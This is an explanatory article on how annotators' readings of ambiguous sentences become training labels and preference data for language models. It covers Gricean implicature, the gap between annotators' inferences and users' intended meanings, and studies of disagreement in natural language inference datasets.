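# Human interpretations of ambiguous language as training data for machine learning

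## What does it mean to train a model on people's interpretations?

Many machine-learning systems learn to handle language from people's judgements of what it means. A developer collects utterances, which are sentences, social-media posts or chatbot requests that someone produced on a particular occasion. The developer asks people, called annotators, to read each utterance and record an interpretation, then trains a model to reproduce what they recorded. This method raises few difficulties when everyone reads an utterance the same way, but when the words allow more than one reading, the annotators have to guess, and the model learns from their guesses.

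A user who types "Summarise the report for the board" into a chatbot may want a summary for the board to read, or may want the gist of a report that somebody wrote for the board. Grammar permits both readings because "for the board" can attach to the verb "summarise" or to the noun "report". This kind of ambiguity is a classic problem in automatic parsing. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) describes the usual task as picking the most plausible attachment when the syntax allows several.

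A user who asks for a summary knows which kind they want. An annotator who reads the request weeks later, without the user's files or earlier messages, has to choose the interpretation that seems more likely. The model then learns to predict the annotator's choice. What the user meant, what the annotator inferred and what the model predicts can therefore differ, and the model learns what users meant only to the extent that annotators guess correctly.

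### What words say and what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave the best-known account of the difference between what a sentence means in general and what a particular person means by using it. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Her sentence doesn't mention the party, but she means that she is not going. Grice's term for meaning one thing by saying another is implicature. It depends on the conversation. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing that day, she would not have meant anything about a party by the same answer. Barb could also cancel the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early.

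Grice held that what a speaker means depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) sets out his 1957 analysis, on which Barb means that she is not going if she intends Alan to believe it, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends his recognition to be part of his reason for believing it. Grice and others later revised these conditions in response to counterexamples but kept intention central. Alan has no direct access to Barb's intentions, so he infers her meaning from her words, his own question and background knowledge, such as that going to a party is not work. He usually does this correctly and without effort, so the inference is easy to overlook, but the meaning he infers is distinct from the meaning Barb intends even when the two match.

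Annotators are further removed from the conversation than Alan is, since nobody was talking to them. In the benchmark *CEI* (2026), a speaker addresses a listener, and an annotator outside the exchange reads a description of the situation and the power relation between the two, then infers the speaker's main emotion. A speaker who says "That's certainly one approach" may feel anger, disgust or even amusement. Annotators might see the board request without any such description of the setting.

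### Ambiguity, underspecification and error

Annotators can disagree about an utterance, or agree and be wrong, for reasons that call for different remedies. An ambiguous utterance has two or more readings, as the board request does. An underspecified one has a clear meaning but leaves out something the hearer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a person with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has one meaning, but the speaker hasn't said which sister.

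The board request has this problem too. Even if the user clears up the ambiguity by confirming that the directors are the audience, the chatbot still doesn't know how long the summary should be, or which report to open if there are three in the folder. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, distinguishes ambiguous requests, where each reading leads to a different but potentially complete answer, from underspecified requests, which the agent can't solve until it obtains the missing information. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecification" more broadly, to include ambiguous words and references. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a list of readings can settle an ambiguity but can't supply a missing fact.

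An annotation error is a labelling mistake, such as when an annotator loses attention or clicks the wrong button. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes such errors from human label variation, in which annotators disagree but each has a defensible reading. The label alone often cannot show whether it is an error, so Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators explain their labels and later judge whether each explanation was valid. Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats them as a flaw in the task design, which clearer guidelines can often fix even when the sentences being labelled are clear.

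All these checks miss one kind of wrong label. An annotator might decide that the board request asks for a directors' summary, give a sensible explanation and stand by it two months later, when in fact the user wanted something else. Although the annotator made no error by any ordinary standard of annotation, the label is false as a record of what the user meant.

### How labels become a training signal

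In supervised learning, a developer gives a model many inputs, each with a label that serves as the right answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and a formula called a loss turns the prediction into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, which is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Suppose 100 annotators label the board request and 70 choose the directors' summary. If the model gives that reading probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at exactly p = 0.7. This holds generally because cross-entropy is what statisticians call a strictly proper score. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) explains that such a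 score reaches its minimum only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Here the "true" distribution is the annotators' split, because the loss is calculated from their labels and not from what the user intended.

Chatbots produce free text, so a fixed list of labels does not suit them. Developers instead collect preference data by showing annotators a prompt with two or more responses and recording which they judge better. A reward model learns from these records to give every response a score. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a response's score and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for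 drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, after supervised learning on example answers that annotators had written. They told annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, but acknowledged that annotators might infer this wrongly because they were not the users.

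Preference data records interpretations indirectly, because annotators choose between responses without being asked which reading of the request is right. Suppose response A addresses the directors, response B condenses the board's own report, and 70% of annotators prefer A. The reward model then fits the data best when it scores A about 0.85 points higher than B. If both responses address the directors, the comparison gives the model no information about which reading the user intended. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be incorrect. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the annotators' preference. Because it trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, a 70–30 split among annotators may result in a chatbot that writes for the directors nearly every time.

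### The gap in symbols

A little notation keeps the speaker's side and the annotator's side apart.

| Symbol | Stands for | In the board request |
|---|---|---|
| u | the utterance | the six words the user typed |
| c | the speaker's context | the user's job, open files and earlier messages |
| m | the intended meaning | the summary the user had in mind |
| c′ | the annotator's context, usually poorer | the request in a labelling queue, with instructions |
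| z | the inferred meaning | the summary the annotator took the user to want |

Training on annotators' labels pushes a model towards estimating P(z | u, c′), the probability that an annotator who sees utterance u in context c′ will interpret it as z. The developer of an assistant usually wants P(m | u, c), the probability that a speaker who said u in context c meant m.

Annotators' readings can differ from what a user meant because of bias or missing context. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the users who send the board request want a summary for directors, but 70% of annotators read it that way, perhaps because that reading comes to mind first. Annotators who knew users' habits perfectly would say 40%, which is the average of P(m | u, c) over all the situations the request might have come from. The difference of 30 percentage points is a bias, which feedback from users could in principle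 correct. But 40% is still a poor answer about any single user, whose open files may leave no doubt about the meaning. This remaining error comes from missing context, which annotators can't recover by reading the request more carefully.

Hiring more annotators does not close the gap between annotators and users either. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) states that if a share p of all potential annotators would choose some label, the average over n randomly sampled annotators is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.7, the typical error is about 20 percentage points with five annotators, under 5 points with a hundred, and under half a point with ten thousand. But the estimate converges on 70%, while the share among users is 40%. Measured against the users' share, the expected squared error is 0.3² + 0.21/n, which is 0.132 with five annotators, 0.092 with a hundred,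 and never below 0.09. Majority voting does not solve the problem. A majority of five annotators would choose the directors' summary about 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 would almost always choose it, although it is the wrong answer for 60% of users.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, reach the same conclusion on a related problem, checking a model's predicted probabilities against unreliable medical or crowdsourced labels. They assume each annotator answers "yes" with probability a when the truth is "no", and with probability b when the truth is "yes". In general, the resulting bias remains even with more examples, averaging or a majority vote. Hanada and Futami correct for it by subtracting a from each label and dividing by b − a, which recovers the right average if a and b are known or can be estimated from the pattern of agreement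 between annotators.

This remedy fails for the board request. Annotators see the same six words whichever summary the user wanted, so they choose the directors' reading 70% of the time in both cases. That makes a equal to b, and the correction divides by zero. The labels contain no information about which user meant what. They could do so only if annotators also saw something that differs between those users, such as a file name or an earlier message.

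A developer can therefore add to c′ or get labels from the person who has c. A label is first-party if it comes from the person who produced the utterance, and third-party if it comes from someone who only reads it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) finds that the two differ significantly for emotions in text. Some preference data is first-party. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, the annotator talks with the model and also picks the better response, so they don't have to guess someone else's purpose. Lambert lists whether one person should do both jobs as an open question, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Prompts that annotators are paid to write also may not resemble what users ask for.

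### When the reader's interpretation is the right target

For some purposes, the developer needs z, the reader's interpretation. A charity that wants to predict how readers will react to a post gains little from a model of what its press officer meant. A tool that warns writers when an email sounds curt also needs to predict the reader's reaction. A label from someone who only reads the text is direct evidence of that reaction, so it suits these uses better than a first-party label of what the writer meant.

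*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalises this case. It treats labelling as a measurement, with errors that come from the item, the annotator and the moment, and it allows two notions of the truth being measured. The first is a single true label for each item, which all annotators approximate. The second is a personal truth for each annotator, and an error is then a label that the annotator would not affirm on later review. For example, if one annotator twice judges "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another twice judges it inoffensive, neither has made a mistake in this second sense. That seems right for offensiveness, but either notion would be a poor standard for the board request. In the paper's case study, the shared truth is the annotators' consensus and the personal truth is the annotator's own settled view, so annotators could score perfectly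 on either and still misjudge what the user wanted.

Even when readers' reactions are the target, it matters whose reactions they are. Followers of an account see a post inside a thread and know the author's sense of humour, while a paid annotator may see the post alone. That annotator's labels predict how strangers would take the post out of context, so they are the right labels only if that is the audience of interest. The purpose can also change after the labels are collected. A moderator who wants to know whether a post will frighten people needs z. If the moderator then has to decide whether its author meant to threaten someone, they need m, and the same labels are now third-party guesses about it.

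## How often do people read the same sentence differently, and why?

The best measurements of disagreement about meaning come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators assume the first sentence, the premise, is true and then judge the second, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, explained these three cases to annotators using the example of a woman on a beach, who must be outside, can't be in her living room, and may or may not have brown hair.

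Many pairs are harder to label. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses one in which a speaker complains that some place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough, and adds that people once "squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and nobody chose neutral. Neither sentence specifies how many people count as "many", so annotators who side with the speaker's complaint think the hypothesis follows, while those who think 40,000 people is a lot think it is false.

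### One label for each pair

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), has about 570,000 pairs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read an image caption as the premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the three labels. The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) was built in a similar way, but its premises came from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

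The developers checked some of the pairs by collecting five labels for each and treating the majority label as correct. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) reports that at least three of the five annotators agreed on 98% of the SNLI pairs chosen for checking, a figure that counts 3–2 splits as agreement. In the development sets, which researchers use to test models while building them, 1,514 of about 10,000 SNLI pairs and 1,599 of about 10,000 MNLI pairs had only three matching labels. The stadium pair is one of these. Two of its five annotators chose "contradiction", but a model that gives that answer is marked wrong because the majority label is entailment.

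### Does disagreement go away with more annotators?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and asked for 50 judgements of each pair. Annotators moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After discarding unreliable annotators and unusable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators' disagreement is only noise or whether annotators fall into camps. Noise alone should scatter the judgements of a sentence pair around one value, more widely for harder pairs, while camps should produce clusters around two or more values. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves to most of the judgements, then checked which better predicted ten judgements they had held back. One curve was enough for most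 pairs. But in 20% of pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the mixture's weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-back judgements. Annotators split, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

This 20% is probably the most useful estimate of how often people split over an inference, because the researchers did not select for contested pairs. It isn't a rate for ordinary language, though, because they balanced the sample across labels and left out sentences longer than 20 words.

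For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original labels matched. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers 1,532 items from a related task about explaining events. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. That is at least 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, and the true figures could be higher because nobody relabelled the other pairs.

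Some of the original splits were accidents of a small sample. Given a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of the first five annotators accepted that she is listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral. Other splits reflected real disagreement. Given a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, 50 of 100 annotators accepted that the person "is falling to safety" and 50 chose neutral.

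Nie and colleagues then asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels per pair on 200 pairs from each source. They compared the two groups' labels with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The two groups divided in nearly the same proportions, with a distance of 0.06 on SNLI pairs and 0.07 on MNLI pairs. Guessing that all three labels were equally common would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30.

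Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators disagree because they see two sentences without any context, and found that disagreement rose when they added context. They made each hypothesis by replacing a word in a Wikipedia sentence, then showed annotators either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, annotators mostly agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking", but were divided when they read a passage about boating on a particular canal.

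The researchers call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge. It also doesn't show that context is useless for working out what a speaker meant, because the annotators got more text but no private knowledge of the writer's purpose, and no writer meant anything by the hypotheses made by swapping words.

### Uncertain annotators or different annotators?

A 50–50 split could mean that every annotator is torn, or that half are sure of one answer and half of another. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) studied this in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, using a dataset called LiveNLI. At least ten annotators judged each of 122 MNLI pairs and explained their choices in writing. They could choose several labels if they felt uncertain, but in 83% of responses they chose only one, and 53% of all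 responses were entailment or contradiction. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from differences between people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone can feel torn and still tick one box, and annotators could also express doubt by choosing "neutral", which the form worded as "can be either true or false".

The researchers had included 12 pairs whose five MNLI labels matched as an attention check, planning to remove annotators who gave a different answer. The check failed because annotators disagreed on these pairs too. One premise says that a museum displays the original wax models of some river gods, and the hypothesis says that thousands of people come to see them. All five MNLI annotators had chosen neutral, but in LiveNLI neutral got 73% of the weight and entailment 23%, with one annotator reasoning that museums generally attract many people. If 73% of people would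 choose neutral, five random annotators would all choose it about one time in five, so five matching labels are weak evidence that everyone agrees.

Annotators can also choose the same label when they read a sentence differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the published version of the study, reports 16 cases in which annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another did because a person who hates dead foliage probably loves summer.

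### Measuring disagreement with entropy

Researchers often summarise a split by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of annotators who chose a label and the sum covers only labels that somebody chose. For five annotators, H is 0 if they all agree and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72, if they split 4–1. With three labels, the highest value is about 1.52, for a 2–2–1 split. Entropy ignores which labels people chose, so three votes for entailment and two for neutral score the same as three for entailment and two for contradiction, although the second split is a sharper conflict.

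Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, tested whether people disagree less when they can see the scene, using entropy to measure disagreement. SNLI suits this test because its premises are captions of photographs that still exist. The researchers took 225 pairs that SNLI labels neutral and had the same five people judge each hypothesis against the caption and, later, against the photograph. The five gave a short explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6 with each judgement. The resulting dataset, VariNLI-VE, has 2,250 annotations.

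| Split of the five labels | Entropy | Pairs, with text | Pairs, with image | Mean confidence, text | Mean confidence, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 105 | 92 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 68 | 68 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 39 | 46 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 | 9 | 11 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.52 | 4 | 8 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

Average entropy was 0.47 with text and 0.54 with images, but the difference is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). The data are consistent with no change or a modest rise, but not with a large fall.

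The average stayed stable even though most individual pairs changed. Entropy fell for 63 pairs, rose for 85, and stayed the same for another 22 whose mix of labels changed. These 170 pairs are 75.6% of the total. Of the rest, 27 went from one unanimous label to another and 28 kept the same distribution.

The annotators' explanations suggest why photographs don't settle disagreements. Given a caption that mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, all five annotators chose neutral for the hypothesis that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because he was shooting and not posing, and one chose entailment because he was clearly hunting. The photograph resolved some uncertainties but gave annotators new details to weigh differently. A photograph also doesn't show how a dog feels. Annotators split 3–2 over whether a dog playing with a football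 is happy, and each kept the same label after seeing the photograph.

Annotators were most confident on unanimous pairs, but average confidence stayed above 4.6 out of 6 for every kind of split. This fits evidence from LiveNLI that people often give different answers with some confidence.

The 75.6% figure should be interpreted cautiously, because one changed vote out of five is enough to alter a pair's entropy. Nobody judged the same version twice, so some of the changes may only reflect people answering differently on another occasion. Riedler and colleagues chose neutral pairs because earlier work had found them especially sensitive to images, so the figure would probably be lower for NLI pairs in general. Most of the 21 annotators were not native English speakers, though they reported high proficiency. Three had co-written the study, but the main findings held without them.

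### What people disagree about

To find the causes of disagreement, Jiang and de Marneffe examined 510 contested MNLI pairs and sorted them into ten categories. The first five in the table below concern what the sentences mean, the next three concern gaps in the guidelines, and the last two concern annotators' habits. The examples are shortened, and the counts come from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, except for the papyrus example, which has the five original labels.

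| Cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Implicature | A village in Cairo sells some of the most authentic papyrus | It is the only place to buy authentic papyrus | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4 / 76 / 20 |
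| Probability | Someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Typos and fragments | "profit rather" | Our profit has not been good | 3 / 90 / 7 |
| Reference | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Time | Co-requesters can't restrict a product's release after it is issued | They can't restrict the timing of its release | 90 / 8 / 2 |
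| Questions | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1 / 59 / 40 |
| Small additions | 58% of the company's hospital beds are empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| Shared wording | The townsfolk make it sound convincing | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

The papyrus example works like Barb's answer about the party. The phrase "some of the most authentic" suggests that other places sell the rest, which makes the hypothesis false. But the writer could cancel this suggestion, so an annotator who sticks to the literal words will choose neutral. In the reference example, annotators who assume that both sentences refer to the same Prime Minister choose contradiction, while those who allow that the two men held the office at different times choose neutral.

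Structural ambiguity has no category of its own in this list. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which is ambiguous in the same way as the board request because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. Nobody expects a cage to talk, so readers might rarely disagree about this sentence. Annotators also largely agreed on some of the unclear pairs in the table. Most accepted the step from technology to electronics, although plenty of technology is not electronic. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that a sentence has only one reading.

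LiveNLI's explanations show that annotators also disagree because they differ over the main point of a sentence. In one hypothesis, the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his stance explained it. This difference appeared in 28 of the 122 pairs. Otherwise, the explanations pointed to broadly the same causes as the linguists' list, but often for different pairs. Agreement between the two sets of causes was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists' categories describe well what could divide people, but they don't reliably explain why annotators disagreed about a particular pair.

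Probability and word meaning are the most common causes of disagreement. In a second round of 110 pairs, Jiang and de Marneffe gave probability as the only cause for 31 and word meaning as the only cause for 32. They classify probability as a kind of uncertainty in sentence meaning, and Jayaweera and Dorr, in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, also treat it as ambiguity in the text. But annotators can agree on what every word about Sir James means and still differ on whether a nod is enough evidence of what he thinks. Their answers also depend on the task. ChaosNLI's instructions defined entailment as "definitely correct", while LiveNLI annotators judged whether the statement was "most likely to be true". Some of this disagreement is about how likely something must be before it "follows", and different instructions could change it without changing how anyone reads the sentences.

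Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found direct evidence in annotators' explanations that people can read a text the same way but label it differently. Two people may both point out that the premise never mentions something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction because they draw the line between the labels differently. Counting NLI disagreements therefore overstates how often people read a sentence differently, even though it misses cases like the winter pair.

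Jayaweera and Dorr would settle disputes about reference and time with clearer guidelines and have researchers concentrate on ambiguity in the text. In one of their examples, the premise describes someone who is halfway to the subway and decides to walk to work instead, and the hypothesis is that this person wakes up early and decides to walk. The hypothesis contradicts the premise if the person decides before setting out, and follows from it if the person decides on the way. A rule about timing would make the labels match by choosing a reading for the annotators, but that reading could differ from what the writer of the hypothesis meant. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method can separate disagreement due to ambiguity from disagreement due to guidelines or annotators' habits.

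### Is it just carelessness?

Mistakes by low-paid annotators working quickly could explain some of this variation, but not a 50–50 split. ChaosNLI's annotators spent a median of 10 seconds on each SNLI pair and 13 on each MNLI pair. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy examples. Those who passed levelled off at about 92% accuracy on check questions with nearly unanimous answers. An error rate of around 8% could by itself explain the seven people who were sure that the woman with headphones was listening to music.

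Some errors are harder to spot. In the reference example about the Prime Minister, 24 of 100 annotators chose entailment, although neither reading supports it. Hurried annotators may have matched the names and the title without checking who held the office.

The strongest evidence for the sceptic comes from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose annotators later reviewed their own labels and explanations. In 188 of 500 pairs (37.6%), annotators rejected at least one of their own labels. They upheld 88.6% of their explanations overall, but each pair had almost four, so rejecting about one in nine affected many pairs. Removing the rejected labels cut the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so error accounted for part of the apparent variation, but much of it remained. Some rejections may have been changes of mind, since annotators saw everyone's explanations during the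 review.

LiveNLI's explanations suggest less carelessness, since they revealed a misreading in only six responses, across three sentence pairs. But having to justify an answer probably makes people read more carefully, so this rate may not apply to annotators who only choose a label.

Random slips also can't explain why particular annotators keep differing in the same way. Hong and colleagues found that, of the four people who labelled the pairs in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, one chose neutral nearly 60% of the time and another only 44%. Chew and colleagues found in the later reviews that some annotators were consistently stricter, and that some were especially likely to accept each other's labels. They count this as evidence for human label variation but not proof, since two people may agree because they share a bad habit. Shared wording is one such habit, and models can learn it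 too. People can also be consistently wrong, and four annotators are too few to show how common such patterns are.

Plank accepts that errors occur but argues that treating all differences between annotators as a problem throws away information. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She argues that a single correct label affects every stage of machine learning, because developers build the dataset around it, train the model to produce it and score the model's output against it. She asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels, along with details about the annotators and the labelling process. The evidence supports this request more than it supports treating every minority label as a valid reading. But publishing labels only helps if there are enough of them. The parachute and headphones pairs began with the same split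 in SNLI, three votes for entailment and two for neutral, and it took 100 more labels to show that people divide evenly over one and nearly all choose neutral for the other.

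## How are people's interpretations collected?

Extra labels can show that people disagree about a sentence, but annotators can only report what the form lets them record. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, an NLI dataset built to study ambiguity. One of its examples pairs the sentence "John and Anna are married" with the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple." The first sentence could mean that they are married to each other or just that each of them has a spouse. The hypothesis is false under the first reading and may be true or false under the second.

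### One label, several labels or a number

In the simplest format, the annotator sees the two sentences and picks one of three labels. When Liu and colleagues gave this pair to nine annotators, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. The labels don't show whether the five who chose neutral missed the other reading or noticed it and thought it less likely.

Most people can apparently see both readings of an ambiguous sentence once someone points them out. After labelling each ambiguous pair, the annotators saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three paraphrases. Usually two were real readings and the third was a distractor, which the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. On average, 93.7% of annotators accepted all the real readings, but they also accepted the distractor 46.7% of the time. Some distractors may have been good paraphrases, so this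 doesn't prove that people were accepting paraphrases indiscriminately. Still, it is easier to recognise a reading on a list than to think of it unprompted.

A form that allows several labels would let an annotator tick both neutral and contradiction for the John and Anna example. The developer would learn that the annotator considers both answers possible, but not which reading goes with which label or whether one reading is much more likely. An annotator who sees only one reading but is unsure what counts as a couple might also tick both labels.

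People rarely give more than one label, even when they are allowed to. In VariErr NLI, a dataset from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators could give each of 500 sentence pairs as many labels as they liked, or answer "I don't know". They gave 1,933 labels and 331 "I don't know" answers, or about 1.13 answers per person per pair, although the researchers had chosen the pairs from ones that people were already known to disagree about.

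*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the labels with a probability. Annotators saw five sentence pairs at a time and moved a slider for each to show how likely the hypothesis was, adjusting the five answers relative to one another. The scale gave extra room to values near 0 and 1, so people could distinguish unlikely hypotheses from nearly impossible ones. The researchers collected estimates for 61,597 SNLI pairs.

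The estimates varied widely within a single label. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", SNLI labels five hypotheses neutral. The average estimate was 95% for the hypothesis that he performs a song, but 0.6% for the one that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium.

Probability estimates work less well when the sentence is ambiguous. Suppose one annotator takes a sentence to mean that John and Anna are married to each other and puts the chance that they are "not a couple" at 0%, while another takes it to mean only that each has a spouse and puts the chance at 90%. The average is 45%, which neither of them believes. Chen and colleagues collected two or three estimates per pair and used the average as the correct answer, so this kind of disagreement would look the same as uncertainty shared by all the annotators.

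People may rarely agree that something is uncertain. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 25 to 30 probability estimates for each of 210 pairs, such as a drought and the possibility that crops perished. Annotators often agreed closely that something was very likely or very unlikely, but they never agreed closely on a middling probability. An average near 50% is therefore weak evidence that people consider something about as likely as not.

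The estimates for each pair still scattered around one value, and a statistical test found no pair with separate clusters, though a test on fewer than 30 estimates could miss a small cluster. Kamath and colleagues conclude that people read these short, handwritten sentences in the same way and differed only over likelihood. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, by contrast, found signs of separate clusters in a fifth of their NLI pairs.

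### Asking annotators for their reasons

An explanation can reveal which reading an annotator had in mind. Someone who labels the John and Anna pair neutral might write, "They could be married to other people." Someone who chooses entailment and writes, "It says they are married," has probably missed the word "not" in the hypothesis.

VariErr NLI uses explanations to tell annotators' mistakes from defensible readings. In the first round, three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they gave. At least a month later, each of the four saw all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

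A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it to that pair later rejected their own explanation for it. If two or more labels remain, the researchers treat the difference as human label variation.

In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four accepted this reasoning. Another chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5, but rejected this reasoning in the second round, although two of the others accepted it. The contradiction label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it withdrew it, but a majority vote among the other three would have kept it.

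Agreement between annotators depends on who judges the explanations. It was 0.35 at first, after adjusting for chance. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their own writers rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead removed those that most colleagues did not accept. Some of this rise is automatic, because deleting unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about.

Chew and colleagues found that whether annotators rejected their own labels depended far more on the annotator than on the sentence pair, so the error count partly measures how self-critical the four annotators were. The odds of annotators rejecting their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs, which suggests that people tend to stand by a defensible reading even when others disagree. But the researchers used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous pairs, so this isn't an independent test.

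Explanations can also expose errors that vote counts miss. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how suspicious they looked and checked the top 100 against errors annotators had identified in their own work. Ranking by how few of three fellow annotators approved the explanations found 47 errors. Ranking by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen the label found 35, and a random ranking would find about 15.

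### Writing out each reading

Annotators can also rewrite an ambiguous sentence once for each meaning. For AmbiEnt, 37 linguistics students chose every label that fitted a pair of sentences and, if more than one fitted, rewrote the ambiguous sentence to match each label. Two students worked on each pair independently, and one of the researchers then merged their answers and could add readings that both had missed. The finished dataset has 1,645 examples, 35.2% of them ambiguous.

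The researchers wrote or selected 142 of the examples themselves and generated the rest with a language model. They prompted it with pairs similar to one on which annotators had disagreed, and kept only the generated pairs for which a second model's prediction was uncertain. They counted a reading only if it changed the NLI label. The examples therefore don't show how often ordinary sentences are ambiguous.

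Rewriting removed most of the disagreement. The nine annotators who labelled the John and Anna pair also labelled it with each rewritten premise:

| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| John and Anna are both married | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| John and Anna are married to each other | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two annotators who chose entailment perhaps took "both married" to imply that John and Anna had different spouses. Across the ambiguous examples, chance-adjusted agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67, so most of the original disagreement came from the ambiguity rather than carelessness or different standards for the labels.

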